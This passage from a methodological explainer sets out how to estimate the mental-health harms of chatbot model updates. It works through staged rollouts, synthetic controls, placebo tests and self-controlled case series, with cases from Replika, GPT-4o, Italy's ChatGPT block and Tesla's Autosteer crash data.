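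This objection is convincing when the company already has good evidence that the new version is safer. It is weaker when nobody knows which version is safer, because people who get the update are also taking a risk. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and 1% of them stay on the old version for twelve weeks. If the old version causes 1 more crisis per million user-weeks than the new one, the holdout leads to about 96 extra crises. If the new version is the riskier one by the same amount, it causes about 9,500 extra crises among everyone else in that time. A company that used the holdout to detect the problem after four weeks, and then withdrew the update, could prevent about two thirds of them.

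The company can reduce the ethical problems and still compare the two versions. It can add urgent safety fixes to both, set a level of harm at which it will end the study, and randomly assign only users who volunteer. With only volunteers, the result would apply most directly to people who volunteer, who may be less vulnerable than those who don't.

Another option is to give everyone the update within a few months but choose the order at random. Medical researchers call this a *stepped-wedge trial*. *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2024) proposes a way to analyse both these trials and non-random rollouts by combining simple comparisons between two groups. The comparison between updated and waiting users gets weaker as the waiting group shrinks, and it ends when the last users get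 the update.

A long holdout is also hard to interpret if the company keeps changing its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Comparing users held back for a year with everyone else would measure the combined effect of every update in that time. To estimate each update's effect separately, the company would need a new holdout group for each one, and would have to give that group and its comparison group the same later changes.

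### The data this method needs

The company first needs to record how it chose the groups, who was in each, and when each person was due to get the update. It should keep these records even for people who switch versions or stop using the product. If the update drives distressed people away and the analyst counts only those who stayed, the update will look safer than it is.

A separate log should show which version produced each answer. The analyst can use it to measure how many people switched and to check whether the company changed the update between stages.

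The rate of harm in both groups has to come from the same classifier or medical records. If users weren't assigned at random, the data also has to cover a period before the release. There also have to be enough users to detect the harm, which can mean many millions for rare events such as suicide.

Finally, the analyst needs to know when other product changes were made and who got them. Companies have most of this information, but outsiders can usually see only the releases by plan and country, where the parallel-trends assumption is hardest to defend.

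## Synthetic controls

When a company gives everyone an update at once, no users remain on the old version for comparison. Rival chatbots can be used instead, but any single rival may have a different rate of harm, or its users may react differently to the news. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of several products that didn't get the update. The analyst chooses weights that make the average match the updated chatbot's rate of harm before the release, and any gap afterwards is the estimated effect.

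### Choosing the weights

Suppose an analyst knows the number of harmful events per million users for three chatbots, one of which gets an update at the end of month 3.

| Events per million users | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (after the update) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated chatbot | 10 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Chatbot A | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Chatbot B | 14 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Synthetic control (⅔ A + ⅓ B) | 10 | 12 | 11 | **12** |

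Before the update, A's rate is always 2 too low and B's is always 4 too high, but two thirds of A plus one third of B matches exactly. In month 4 that average is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 16 = 12. The estimated effect is therefore 15 − 12 = 3 events per million users, a rate ratio of 1.25. With more rivals, the formula is:

**effect = updated chatbot's rate − (weight 1 × rival 1's rate + weight 2 × rival 2's rate + …)**

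The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Within those limits, a computer finds the weights that minimize the squared gaps before the update. It can also match other characteristics that predict harm, such as the share of conversations about personal problems. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains that the limits on the weights prevent extrapolation, since an average can't go beyond the range of the real products in it. The weights depend only on data from before the update, so an analyst can publish them in advance, which prevents adjusting them later to get a preferred answer.

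Difference-in-differences would also give 3 here, because both rivals' rates rose by 1 above their earlier averages and the updated chatbot's rose by 4. The methods disagree when the same event affects products by different amounts. Suppose no chatbot had been updated and news coverage raised every average rate by a third. A would go from 9 to 12, B from 15 to 20 and the third chatbot from 11 to 14.7. The synthetic control correctly predicts 14.7. Difference-in-differences predicts 14 with A as the control and 16 with B, so either way it finds an effect that doesn't exist. A synthetic control assumes that, without the update, the weighted average of the rivals' rates would have kept matching the updated chatbot's rate, but it doesn't need parallel trends between that chatbot and each rival.

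*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) uses the method to study a tobacco control programme that California's voters approved in 1988. It excludes states that had adopted similar programmes or sharply raised cigarette taxes, leaving 38 for comparison. Californians bought about 90 packs of cigarettes per person in 1988, compared with an average of 114 in those 38 states. The synthetic control, a weighted average of Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah, had sales of 92 packs per person that year and was within half a pack of California's figures for 1975 and 1980. By 2000, California's sales were about 26 packs per person below those of the synthetic control.

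### When no good match exists

If the updated chatbot has a higher rate of harm than every rival, no weighted average of the rivals can match its rate. This could easily happen with a product as unusual as ChatGPT. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that allowing negative weights, or weights that don't add up to one, may improve the match in such cases, but the analyst then extrapolates beyond any product that exists. Abadie advises against using an ordinary synthetic control when the match is poor.

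A good match can also mislead if its products are very different from the updated one. A mixture of a companion app and a coding assistant might match a general chatbot's rate of harm for months, then diverge from it after a news story about people in love with AI companions. The analyst should therefore exclude unsuitable products before calculating any weights.

Chance can also produce a gap. If each chatbot in the example had only 1 million users, the monthly rates would be based on just 8 to 16 events, and counts that small typically vary by 3 or 4 from month to month. A gap of 3 would then be very weak evidence that the update had an effect. With 100 million users each, the chance variation would be only 0.3 or 0.4 events per million.

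The updated chatbot's pre-launch rates must not include any of the update's effect, but they will if the company tested the new version on some users before launch. Abadie suggests moving the update's start date in the analysis back to before any such effect could have begun. If that date is too early, the estimated effect in the first periods should be close to zero, and the later estimates remain usable.

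### Judging the result with placebos

To find out how often a gap of 3 would appear without an update, the analyst repeats the procedure for each rival as if it had been updated. Some products are harder to match than others, so Abadie and colleagues divide each product's typical gap after the update by its typical gap before. The p-value is the share of all products, including the updated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the updated chatbot's.

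In the example, A has the lowest rate of the three, so its closest match is the updated chatbot alone. The gap between them is 2 before the update and 5 afterwards, a ratio of 2.5. B has the highest rate, and its gap from its closest match shrinks from 4 to 1, a ratio of 0.25. The updated chatbot's gap grows from 0 to 3, so it has the largest ratio. But one of three products has to come first, and if the update did nothing, each is equally likely to. The p-value is therefore one third, and it couldn't have been lower even if the gap had been 300:

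**smallest possible p-value = 1 ÷ (number of comparison products + 1)**

Reaching the usual significance threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 comparison products, and there are probably fewer large general chatbots than that. The same problem arises outside AI. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviewed 31 papers that used the method and found that small datasets were very common.

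Adding small apps to reach 19 would create a different problem. With many products and only a few months of data, some combination will often match the updated chatbot by chance, and the match won't last. Abadie warns that this risk grows with the number of comparison units and shrinks with the length of the history before the event.

If there are few comparison products, the analyst can instead pretend that the update happened on earlier dates. Abadie describes such a test for an earlier study, which found that German reunification in 1990 reduced West Germany's income per person relative to a synthetic control made from five other rich countries. With the date moved back to 1980, the synthetic control still tracked West Germany for the next ten years, and a gap opened only around 1990. Removing each of the five countries in turn also gave similar results. The chatbot example would fail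 this last check, since no match is possible without both A and B.

An analyst can repeat the analysis for many false dates. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a regression to compare activity in several kinds of Reddit community before and after ChatGPT's launch, then ran it again for 66 dates when ChatGPT didn't exist. The launch estimates were about the same as those for the false dates, so existing trends explain them. The periods around neighbouring dates overlap, though, so the 66 tests aren't independent.

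### News, rival updates and people who switch

The table shows how other events in month 4 would change the estimate in the example, where the true effect is 3.

| Other event in month 4 | Updated chatbot | A | B | Synthetic control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| News about AI in general adds 2 to every rate | 17 | 12 | 18 | 14 | 3 |
| News about the updated chatbot adds 2 to its rate | 17 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
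| A's own update lowers its rate by 3 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| High-risk users leave the updated chatbot for A | 14 | 11.5 | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| High-risk users leave A for the updated chatbot | 16 | 8.5 | 16 | 11 | 5 |

Publicity cancels out only if it affects the synthetic control as much as it affects the updated chatbot. A documentary about AI and loneliness might affect both equally. The news stories of late April 2025 named ChatGPT, so they could have increased reports about ChatGPT without changing those about Claude or Gemini. Using per-user rates corrects for growth in users, but not for a change in one product's mix of users.

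Rival companies update their models too. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 four weeks after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a comparison of ChatGPT with Claude that ran into June would have measured the difference between the effects of the two companies' updates. Abadie recommends excluding comparison units that undergo a similar change during the study. If every large chatbot changes every month or two, this rule could exclude all the chatbots available for comparison.

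People who switch products can make an update look harmful or harmless even if switching doesn't change their own risk. If a warmer model attracts lonely people from a rival, its crisis rate rises and the rival's falls. If cautious answers drive them away, the opposite happens. An analyst could leave out the rivals that exchange the most users with the updated chatbot, but those are probably the ones most like it. Abadie describes the same dilemma with neighbouring regions, which share economic conditions but are also the most likely to be affected by each other's policies. When people use several chatbots, a crisis that began with one may also appear in another's count.

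### Countries, languages and types of user

There are more countries than chatbots to use as controls, but countries can serve this purpose only if some of them don't get the update. In 2023, the petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did so in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) mainly compared those three countries with Australia by difference-in-differences. The tool made the typical petition about 54 words (49%) longer, but didn't make petitions more likely to get a comment within a month. The estimated change was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave consistent results.

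Corpus and colleagues left out the 26 weeks before the full launch because Change.org was testing the tool then and they didn't know which users had it. They also found that petitions became noticeably shorter when the website briefly switched the tool to a different language model in mid-2024. By then all four main countries had the tool, so none could be used to estimate what would have happened without the switch. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o has the same problem because it reached users everywhere within two days.

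Language groups are useful if an update changes answers in some languages but not others. A company might train a new version only on ratings from English-speaking users. But answers in Italian could still become more flattering, and the comparison would then understate the effect. The analyst should check for this by sending the same prompts in each language to the old and new versions.

Comparing groups of users with different interests poses a similar problem. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) proposes comparing people who have the same version but use it for different tasks, since an update may improve coding more than creative writing, and tests the idea on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks. It also warns that people may move towards the tasks that have improved, which would make it hard to separate the quality of the answers from the demand for them.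 An analyst studying harm could compare people who discuss personal problems with people who write code, classifying everyone by what they did before the update. But the updated model may flatter the coders too, and a news story about chatbot therapy would mostly affect the people who discuss personal problems. Dividing users into 20 such groups would make a p-value of 0.05 arithmetically possible, but every group would still be exposed to the update.

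### Italy's ChatGPT block

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. The block was a sudden loss of access rather than an update, but it affected one country, so neighbouring countries could serve as controls.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data from 25 European Union countries to estimate how many Italians tried to get around the block. Its method, a *generalised synthetic control*, finds the patterns that the other countries share, estimates how strongly Italy followed each pattern before the block, and uses them to predict Italy's figures afterwards. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week, on a 0-to-100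 scale that Google standardises for each country. About 9% more people than predicted used the unlisted relays of Tor, free software that hides a user's location. These relays are harder to block than Tor's ordinary ones, whose number of users hardly changed.

Because the block didn't remove ChatGPT from everyone in Italy, a study that treated every Italian as unexposed would understate the effect of losing access. An analysis by assigned version similarly understates an update's effect when some people switch back to the old version. Programmers in Italy could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that the block didn't affect.

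Researchers used difference-in-differences to study how the block affected programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and reached three different answers. The updated paper is *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The longest study is *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
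| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria and France | Two working days before and two after | Software releases fell by about half among users who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change in the amount or quality of output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week block and four weeks after | Productivity fell by 6.4% during the block |

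The drop of about half is the least convincing of these results, because only 2.4% of those users released software on a given day and the other three measures of their activity showed no significant change. The 2024 version, which supersedes the earlier one, covers over 36,000 users instead of about 8,000. It found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show an effect on software projects, which go through long cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, but over a longer period, other differences between countries are also more likely to affect the result. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France.

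None of these studies measured mental health, and the block was probably too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose 2 million Italians had been using ChatGPT every week, with 2 crises per million user-weeks, or 16 crises in four weeks. If ChatGPT had raised their risk by half, a block that nobody evaded would have prevented about 5 of those crises, too few to notice in a national count of psychiatric admissions. Any effect found would also be that of the models of early 2023, a year before GPT-4o existed.

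### Two related methods

*Synthetic difference-in-differences* allows a constant gap between the updated product and the weighted average, so the average only has to match the product's changes over time. Suppose a chatbot's rates are 20, 22 and 21 in the three months before an update and 26 afterwards. No weighted average of A and B is as high as the chatbot's earlier rates, but B's rate is 6 lower in each of those months. B's rate afterwards is 16, so adding the gap of 6 gives a prediction of 22 and an effect of 4. The method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the comparison products' later rates. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) applies the method to activity on GitHub. The method is useful for an extreme product like ChatGPT, but the analyst has to assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the update.

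A *Bayesian structural time series* combines the updated product's own trend and seasonal pattern with the rates of other products to estimate a range of likely values for the updated product's rate had there been no update. The weights on the other products can be negative and needn't add up to one. Unlike a placebo ranking, the method can measure uncertainty even with only two other products. But the width of the range depends on assumptions, such as how quickly trends can change, and two other products provide little evidence for testing them.

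### The data this method needs

The analyst needs the same measure of harm for every product. Companies define and detect worrying conversations differently, so the analyst can't directly compare OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT with Anthropic's for Claude. If several companies agreed to share samples of conversations, an independent researcher could run one classifier on all of them, but would have to measure its errors separately for each product. Outsiders could instead use hospital notes that name the chatbot, although these have detection bias.

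Each product also needs regular user counts and a long history before the update. The version of GPT-4o that the April 2025 update replaced was four weeks old, so monthly figures would give only one pre-update point to match.

Finally, the analyst needs the dates of every rival's updates and an estimate of how many people switch products or use several at once. Companies can see when someone stops using their own chatbot but usually not where that person goes, so the estimate would probably have to come from surveys or from people who agree to share their browsing history.

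## Comparing users with themselves

Two chatbots can have different rates of harm only because different people use them. An analyst can avoid this problem by following the same people from one version to the next. A person's childhood, family history of psychosis and long-standing loneliness are the same before and after an update, so they can't explain a change in that person's risk, even if nobody has measured them.

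Following the same people also removes most user-mix shift. In an earlier example, the average rate of crises rose by 44% only because people seeking personal advice became a larger share of users. People who joined after the update never used the old version, so this comparison excludes them. It also removes every lasting difference between people, not just the differences between topics that reweighting to a fixed mix of topics removes.

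Comparing users with themselves does not account for changes in their lives, such as a marriage ending in the week of an update. These events bias the result only if they tend to coincide with the update, as exams would if a company released it in May.

### The self-controlled case series

The statistician Paddy Farrington introduced the *self-controlled case series* in 1995 to study the side effects of vaccines. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the method needs data only from people who had the harmful event. The analyst compares how often the event happened during or soon after exposure with how often it happened to the same people at other times.

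Suppose 100 people each had one crisis during twelve weeks, and each used a chatbot's new version for four of those weeks and the old version for the other eight. If the version made no difference, about 33 of the crises should fall in weeks on the new version. If 50 do, the relative rate is (50 ÷ 4) ÷ (50 ÷ 8) = 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 3.0.

*A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series* gives the underlying model, which for chatbots becomes:

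**expected crises = weeks × exp(φ + βX)**

Here exp(φ) is the person's own weekly rate on the old version, X is 1 on the new version and 0 on the old, and exp(β) is the rate ratio. Suppose the rate ratio is 2. Someone with a rate of 0.001 a week should have 4 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.008 crises on the new version and 8 × 0.001 = 0.008 on the old. Someone a hundred times more vulnerable should have 0.8 and 0.8. If either person has one crisis, the chance that it falls on the new version is one half, because the person's own rate cancels out:

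**chance = (new weeks × rate ratio) ÷ (new weeks × rate ratio + old weeks)**

The analyst finds the rate ratio that best fits the timing of all the crises, and can leave out people who had no crisis because they provide no information about timing. Outsiders could therefore use the method without knowing how many users a chatbot has, provided they knew which version each person in crisis had been using, and when. But the method gives only a ratio, so a doubling could mean one extra crisis per million users or one per thousand.

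The method works best for harm that appears soon after exposure. Researchers should date each case by its first signs, not by the hospital admission.

### When everyone switches on the same day

Children get vaccinated at different ages, so researchers can divide the observation period into age bands and separate the vaccine's effect from the effect of age. They can do the same with calendar dates if people change versions at different times. But if everyone gets an update on the same day, researchers can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date. Suppose a documentary makes clinicians 50% more likely to record crises during the four weeks of the new version. The observed rate ratio of 2 would then correspond to a true ratio of 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33, but researchers couldn't tell this from the 100 cases.

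In the next example, two groups of equal size each get the new version for four weeks, at different times. The documentary comes out at the start of week 9.

| Recorded crises | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the new version in weeks 5–8 | 20 | **40** | 30 |
| Group with the new version in weeks 9–12 | 20 | 20 | **60** |

The first group is back on the old version in weeks 9–12, so the rise in its crises from 20 to 30 shows the documentary's effect, a factor of 1.5. The second group's crises tripled, so the update's effect is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. This matches the first group's doubling in weeks 5–8, when there was no documentary. Without adjusting for calendar time, the estimate would be (100 ÷ 4) ÷ (90 ÷ 8) = 2.2.

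Users who stay on the old version throughout can also help to estimate the effect of calendar time, but the April 2025 update to GPT-4o left hardly any such users.

### When a crisis changes which version someone uses

When users choose their own switching dates, the dates vary, but a crisis may influence the choice, and the method assumes that it doesn't. Vaccine researchers often face this problem, because sick people postpone their appointments. *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* gives the example of a febrile convulsion that delays a child's measles vaccination. Few convulsions then occur just before vaccination, which makes the convulsion rate without the vaccine look too low and the vaccine look more dangerous than it is.

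The usual remedy is to analyze the time just before exposure separately. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found that hospital admissions dipped in the 28 days before vaccination, so it treated those days as a separate period in its model.

Chatbot users may do the opposite if a breakdown prompts them to try a warmer model. Suppose 15 of the 50 crises on the old version happened in the last week before people switched. Excluding that week leaves 35 crises in seven weeks, or 5 a week, and raises the rate ratio from 2 to 12.5 ÷ 5 = 2.5.

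This remedy works only if the crisis affects later use briefly. Someone whose family takes away their phone may never return to the chatbot. Researchers can then start observation at exposure instead. *A self-controlled case series study to measure the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* did this for people who attended sporting and cultural events during the pandemic, because a positive test would have kept them away. It followed each person for 18 days after the event and compared infection rates between the high-risk and baseline parts of that period. The approach could suit the short-lived April 2025 update, with the following weeks as the baseline. It doesn't suit a version that people keep using, because they have no unexposed time afterwards.

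Sometimes the company switches a user to a different model in response to distress. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. These switches could make the safer model look dangerous. Suppose 50 crises begin on GPT-4o and 50 on a safer model, with equal time on each, and the system moves 40 of the GPT-4o users to the safer model before anyone records their crises. The records will show 10 crises on GPT-4o and 90 on the safer model. To avoid this error, the analyst can assign each crisis to the model that was answering when the first signs of trouble appeared.

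A person in crisis may use the chatbot more, perhaps because they can't sleep. An analyst who defines exposure as heavy use could then mistake a consequence of the crisis for its cause. It is safer to define exposure by the model version available on the person's account.

One crisis can also make another more likely, but the method assumes that repeated events are independent. *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, a study of shingles, dealt with this by counting only each person's first episode, which is valid when the event is rare.

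### When the outcome is death

The method also assumes that the event doesn't end observation, but suicide does. Suppose 60 people die by suicide, 40 during eight weeks on the old version and 20 during the next four weeks on the new one. The rate is 5 a week throughout. If the analyst stops observing each person at death, the 40 who died first have no time on the new version, so they drop out of the comparison. The remaining 20 all died on the new version, so the estimated risk is infinitely higher on the new version than on the old one.

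If the company switched everyone on a fixed date, the analyst can include the weeks that users who died would have spent on each version. The rate ratio is then (20 ÷ 4) ÷ (40 ÷ 8) = 1. This isn't possible when users choose their own dates, because nobody knows when someone who died would have switched. The analyst can instead start observation at exposure, but again only for a version that people stop using.

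If everyone receives an update on the same date, researchers know which version a user who died would have had afterward, but they can't separate the effect of the version from other changes over time. Voluntary switching makes that separation possible because the dates vary, but researchers can't know when a user who died would have switched. A staged rollout in random order avoids both problems, since the dates vary between people and the company knows them in advance.

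### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023, the AI companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could see sexual content. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". The company restored the feature for existing users in March.

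For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. They counted posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die".

| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
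| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of posts about mental health problems rose fivefold after the update, but only four such posts came before it, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022 and by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the rise.

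But De Freitas and colleagues compared posts rather than people. The number of posts per day quadrupled, and the removal may have prompted first posts from people who were already struggling. Comparing each person's January posts with the same person's February posts would rule out that explanation, but it would leave out everyone who posted in only one of the two months. Even then, people might have become more willing to discuss their mental health without it getting worse.

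De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the forum data can't establish causation, and they added experiments with imagined updates. In one, 320 users of AI companions imagined either no change or a companion that had become cold and rejected them. Their average mourning rating was 8 out of 100 with no change and 51 with the cold companion. It fell to 39 if they could return to the old version. The experiment measured what people expect to feel, which may differ from what they would feel.

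### A year before and a year after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed the same people over time. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected all their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with three control groups who had similar earlier activity, language and signs of distress. One group posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, another in forums about voice assistants, and the third hadn't posted about AI assistants at all.

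The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the share of posts with each sign of distress rose among Replika users than in each control group.

| Sign of distress | Chatbot users | Voice-assistant users | Other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |

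Posts about suicidal thoughts, depression and loneliness increased relative to all three groups, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The most serious doubt is about why people started using Replika when they did. If someone's partner leaves and they download the app a week later, their loneliness would have increased even without it. The matching can easily miss this, because a week in which distress doubles raises the average for the whole year by only about 2%. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs, where a brief rise just before the first post would be hard to see.

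The regression adjusted for each person's matched group but not for each person's own average. This matters if people post on different numbers of days. Suppose signs of distress appear in 10% of one person's posts and 2% of another's. If both post equally often, the average is 6%. If the first person then starts posting on twice as many days, the average across all days rises to 7.3%, although neither person's rate has changed. Giving each person their own baseline, as the case series does, would prevent this.

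Yuan and colleagues studied the effect of starting to use Replika, not the effect of a version change. For people who started shortly before February 2023, the first year of use includes the removal of erotic role-play. Some of the distress that the study links to using Replika may therefore have come from losing that feature.

### After GPT-4o was withdrawn

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o could provide a better test, because many subscribers lost the model in August 2025, got it back within days and lost it again in February 2026. If the same people became more distressed after both removals and recovered in between, coincidence would be a less likely explanation than it would be after a single removal.

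Research on the withdrawal has mostly relied on public posts. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of such attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts. These figures describe people who campaigned for GPT-4o. People who felt better without it had little reason to use the hashtag, so the figures don't measure how common distress was among its users.

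*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series to study 19 changes to chatbots and AI companions, drawn from a list of 30 that includes both the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the model's removal. In forums about the affected products, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by an average of 10% when a change took effect. The odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval ran from about −1% to +25%. This increase was larger when a change took away something that sustained users' relationships with the AI.

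Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, the list included only changes that users had visibly objected to. This makes the average response look worse than the response to a typical update. Do and colleagues also measured whole forums, so the rise may reflect new people arriving to complain.

### Distress after a withdrawal

Even if a study comparing users with themselves found that removing GPT-4o left them worse off, that wouldn't show that the model was safe. Suddenly stopping heavy drinking can be dangerous even though alcohol is harmful. Similarly, if a model harms people by making them dependent on it, that dependence will make losing it painful. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) recalled the shock of losing GPT-4o in August and described their emotional dependence on ChatGPT as their biggest concern.

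Distress after a removal doesn't prove dependence either, because people can miss a familiar companion whether it was good or bad for them. The model may have been giving them useful support, or its replacement may be worse. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people expected to mourn slightly even when an imagined update only made their companion better at understanding them (21 out of 100, compared with 14 for no change).

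An analyst should separate the weeks just after a model's removal from the later ones. Suppose a group of people use a model for twelve weeks before the company withdraws it.

| Period | Weeks | Crises | Crises per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | 12 | 120 | 10 |
| Just after its removal | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Later | 8 | 40 | 5 |

The first four weeks after the removal give a rate ratio of 10 ÷ 16 = 0.6, which would suggest that the model had protected people. The remaining eight weeks give 10 ÷ 5 = 2. All twelve weeks combined give about 1.15, which suggests that the model made little difference. Do and colleagues followed each forum for only 14 days after a change, which is too short to reveal such a pattern.

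Lasting relief after a model's removal would be evidence that the model had harmed users, especially if it occurred among people who hadn't chosen to give the model up. The evidence would be stronger if those people kept using the chatbot as much as before, because otherwise they might have improved by spending less time online. The analyst would also have to account for effects of the time of year and for people who stop using the chatbot after the removal.

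## Records and sample sizes

To compare users with themselves, an analyst has to know which version each person was using when their trouble began. A chatbot company logs this but seldom learns which users later went to hospital, and hospitals don't know which version their patients were using. Because the records are separate, harm from an update is hard to test for, even when it is common. The worst harms are also rare, so a study may need hundreds of millions of weeks of use to detect them.

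### Who holds the records

The table shows what the four main designs need.

| Record | Interrupted time series | Staged rollout | Synthetic control | Users compared with themselves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version each user had, and when | Daily share of users is enough | Yes | Daily share of users is enough | Yes | Company |
| Rule that decided who got the update first | No | Yes | No | Yes, if dates differ between users | Company |
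| User counts | Daily or weekly | For each group | For every product | No | Each company; the public sees occasional totals |
| Dated outcomes | Long history before the update | Same measure in both groups | Same measure for every product | First signs of trouble in each person | Company for conversations; hospitals, insurers and death registries for health |
| News volume | Yes | If stories name the new version | If stories name one product | Yes | Public archives |
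| Other product changes | Yes | Yes, and who got them | Yes, including rivals' changes | Yes | Company; release notes give part of it |

Outsiders can count news stories and read release notes, but they can't see the records in the first two rows. Case reports and hospital studies also need the records in the first row.

### Crashes without miles

A dispute about a car update shows how badly a study can go wrong when part of the first row is missing. Tesla's Autosteer software, which keeps a car in its lane, was already in some cars when they were sold and reached others later as a wireless update. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2017), studied 43,781 cars, comparing the rate of crashes that set off an airbag before and after Autosteer was installed. It reported that the rate had dropped by almost 40%, but did not publish the number of crashes or the number of miles driven.

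Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the figures and then sued to get them. The government released them 641 days after the request, according to the company's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The figures covered 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The crash rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles.

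For most of the cars, the data didn't include the mileage at which Tesla had installed Autosteer. Many had only the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it, and some lacked one or both.

| Mileage data available | Cars | Crashes and miles before | Crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
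| Separate readings before and after, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 in **0** | 46 in 78.4 million |
| No reading before or after; NHTSA apparently assumed Autosteer was there from the start | 14,791 | 3 in **0** | 32 in 41.5 million |

The other 135 cars hardly affect the result.

In the last two rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but none of the miles those cars had driven before it, which inflated the earlier crash rate. Leaving out just those 18 crashes shrinks the drop in the crash rate from 39% to 22%.

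For the cars in the second row, NHTSA left out all of the roughly 59 million miles driven between the two readings. The crash rate in this group rose by about 60% after installation if the cars drove all of those miles before it, but fell by 77% if they drove them all afterwards. The data for these cars therefore can't show whether the crash rate rose or fell.

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete data. Their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 143%. But this doesn't show that Autosteer was dangerous, because these cars were only 13% of the total and Quality Control Systems Corp. would not vouch for the accuracy of their data. Cars wrecked before they could get Autosteer would also be missing, which would make the earlier rate look too low. Studies of suicide have the same problem when people die before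 they get the new version.

NHTSA also had no comparison group. Quality Control Systems Corp. points out that the agency could have asked for data on the same models without Autopilot, the package that includes Autosteer. Some of the earlier miles came before Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking, which could have reduced crashes by itself. Neither the 40% drop nor the 59% rise is a trustworthy estimate of Autosteer's effect on crashes.

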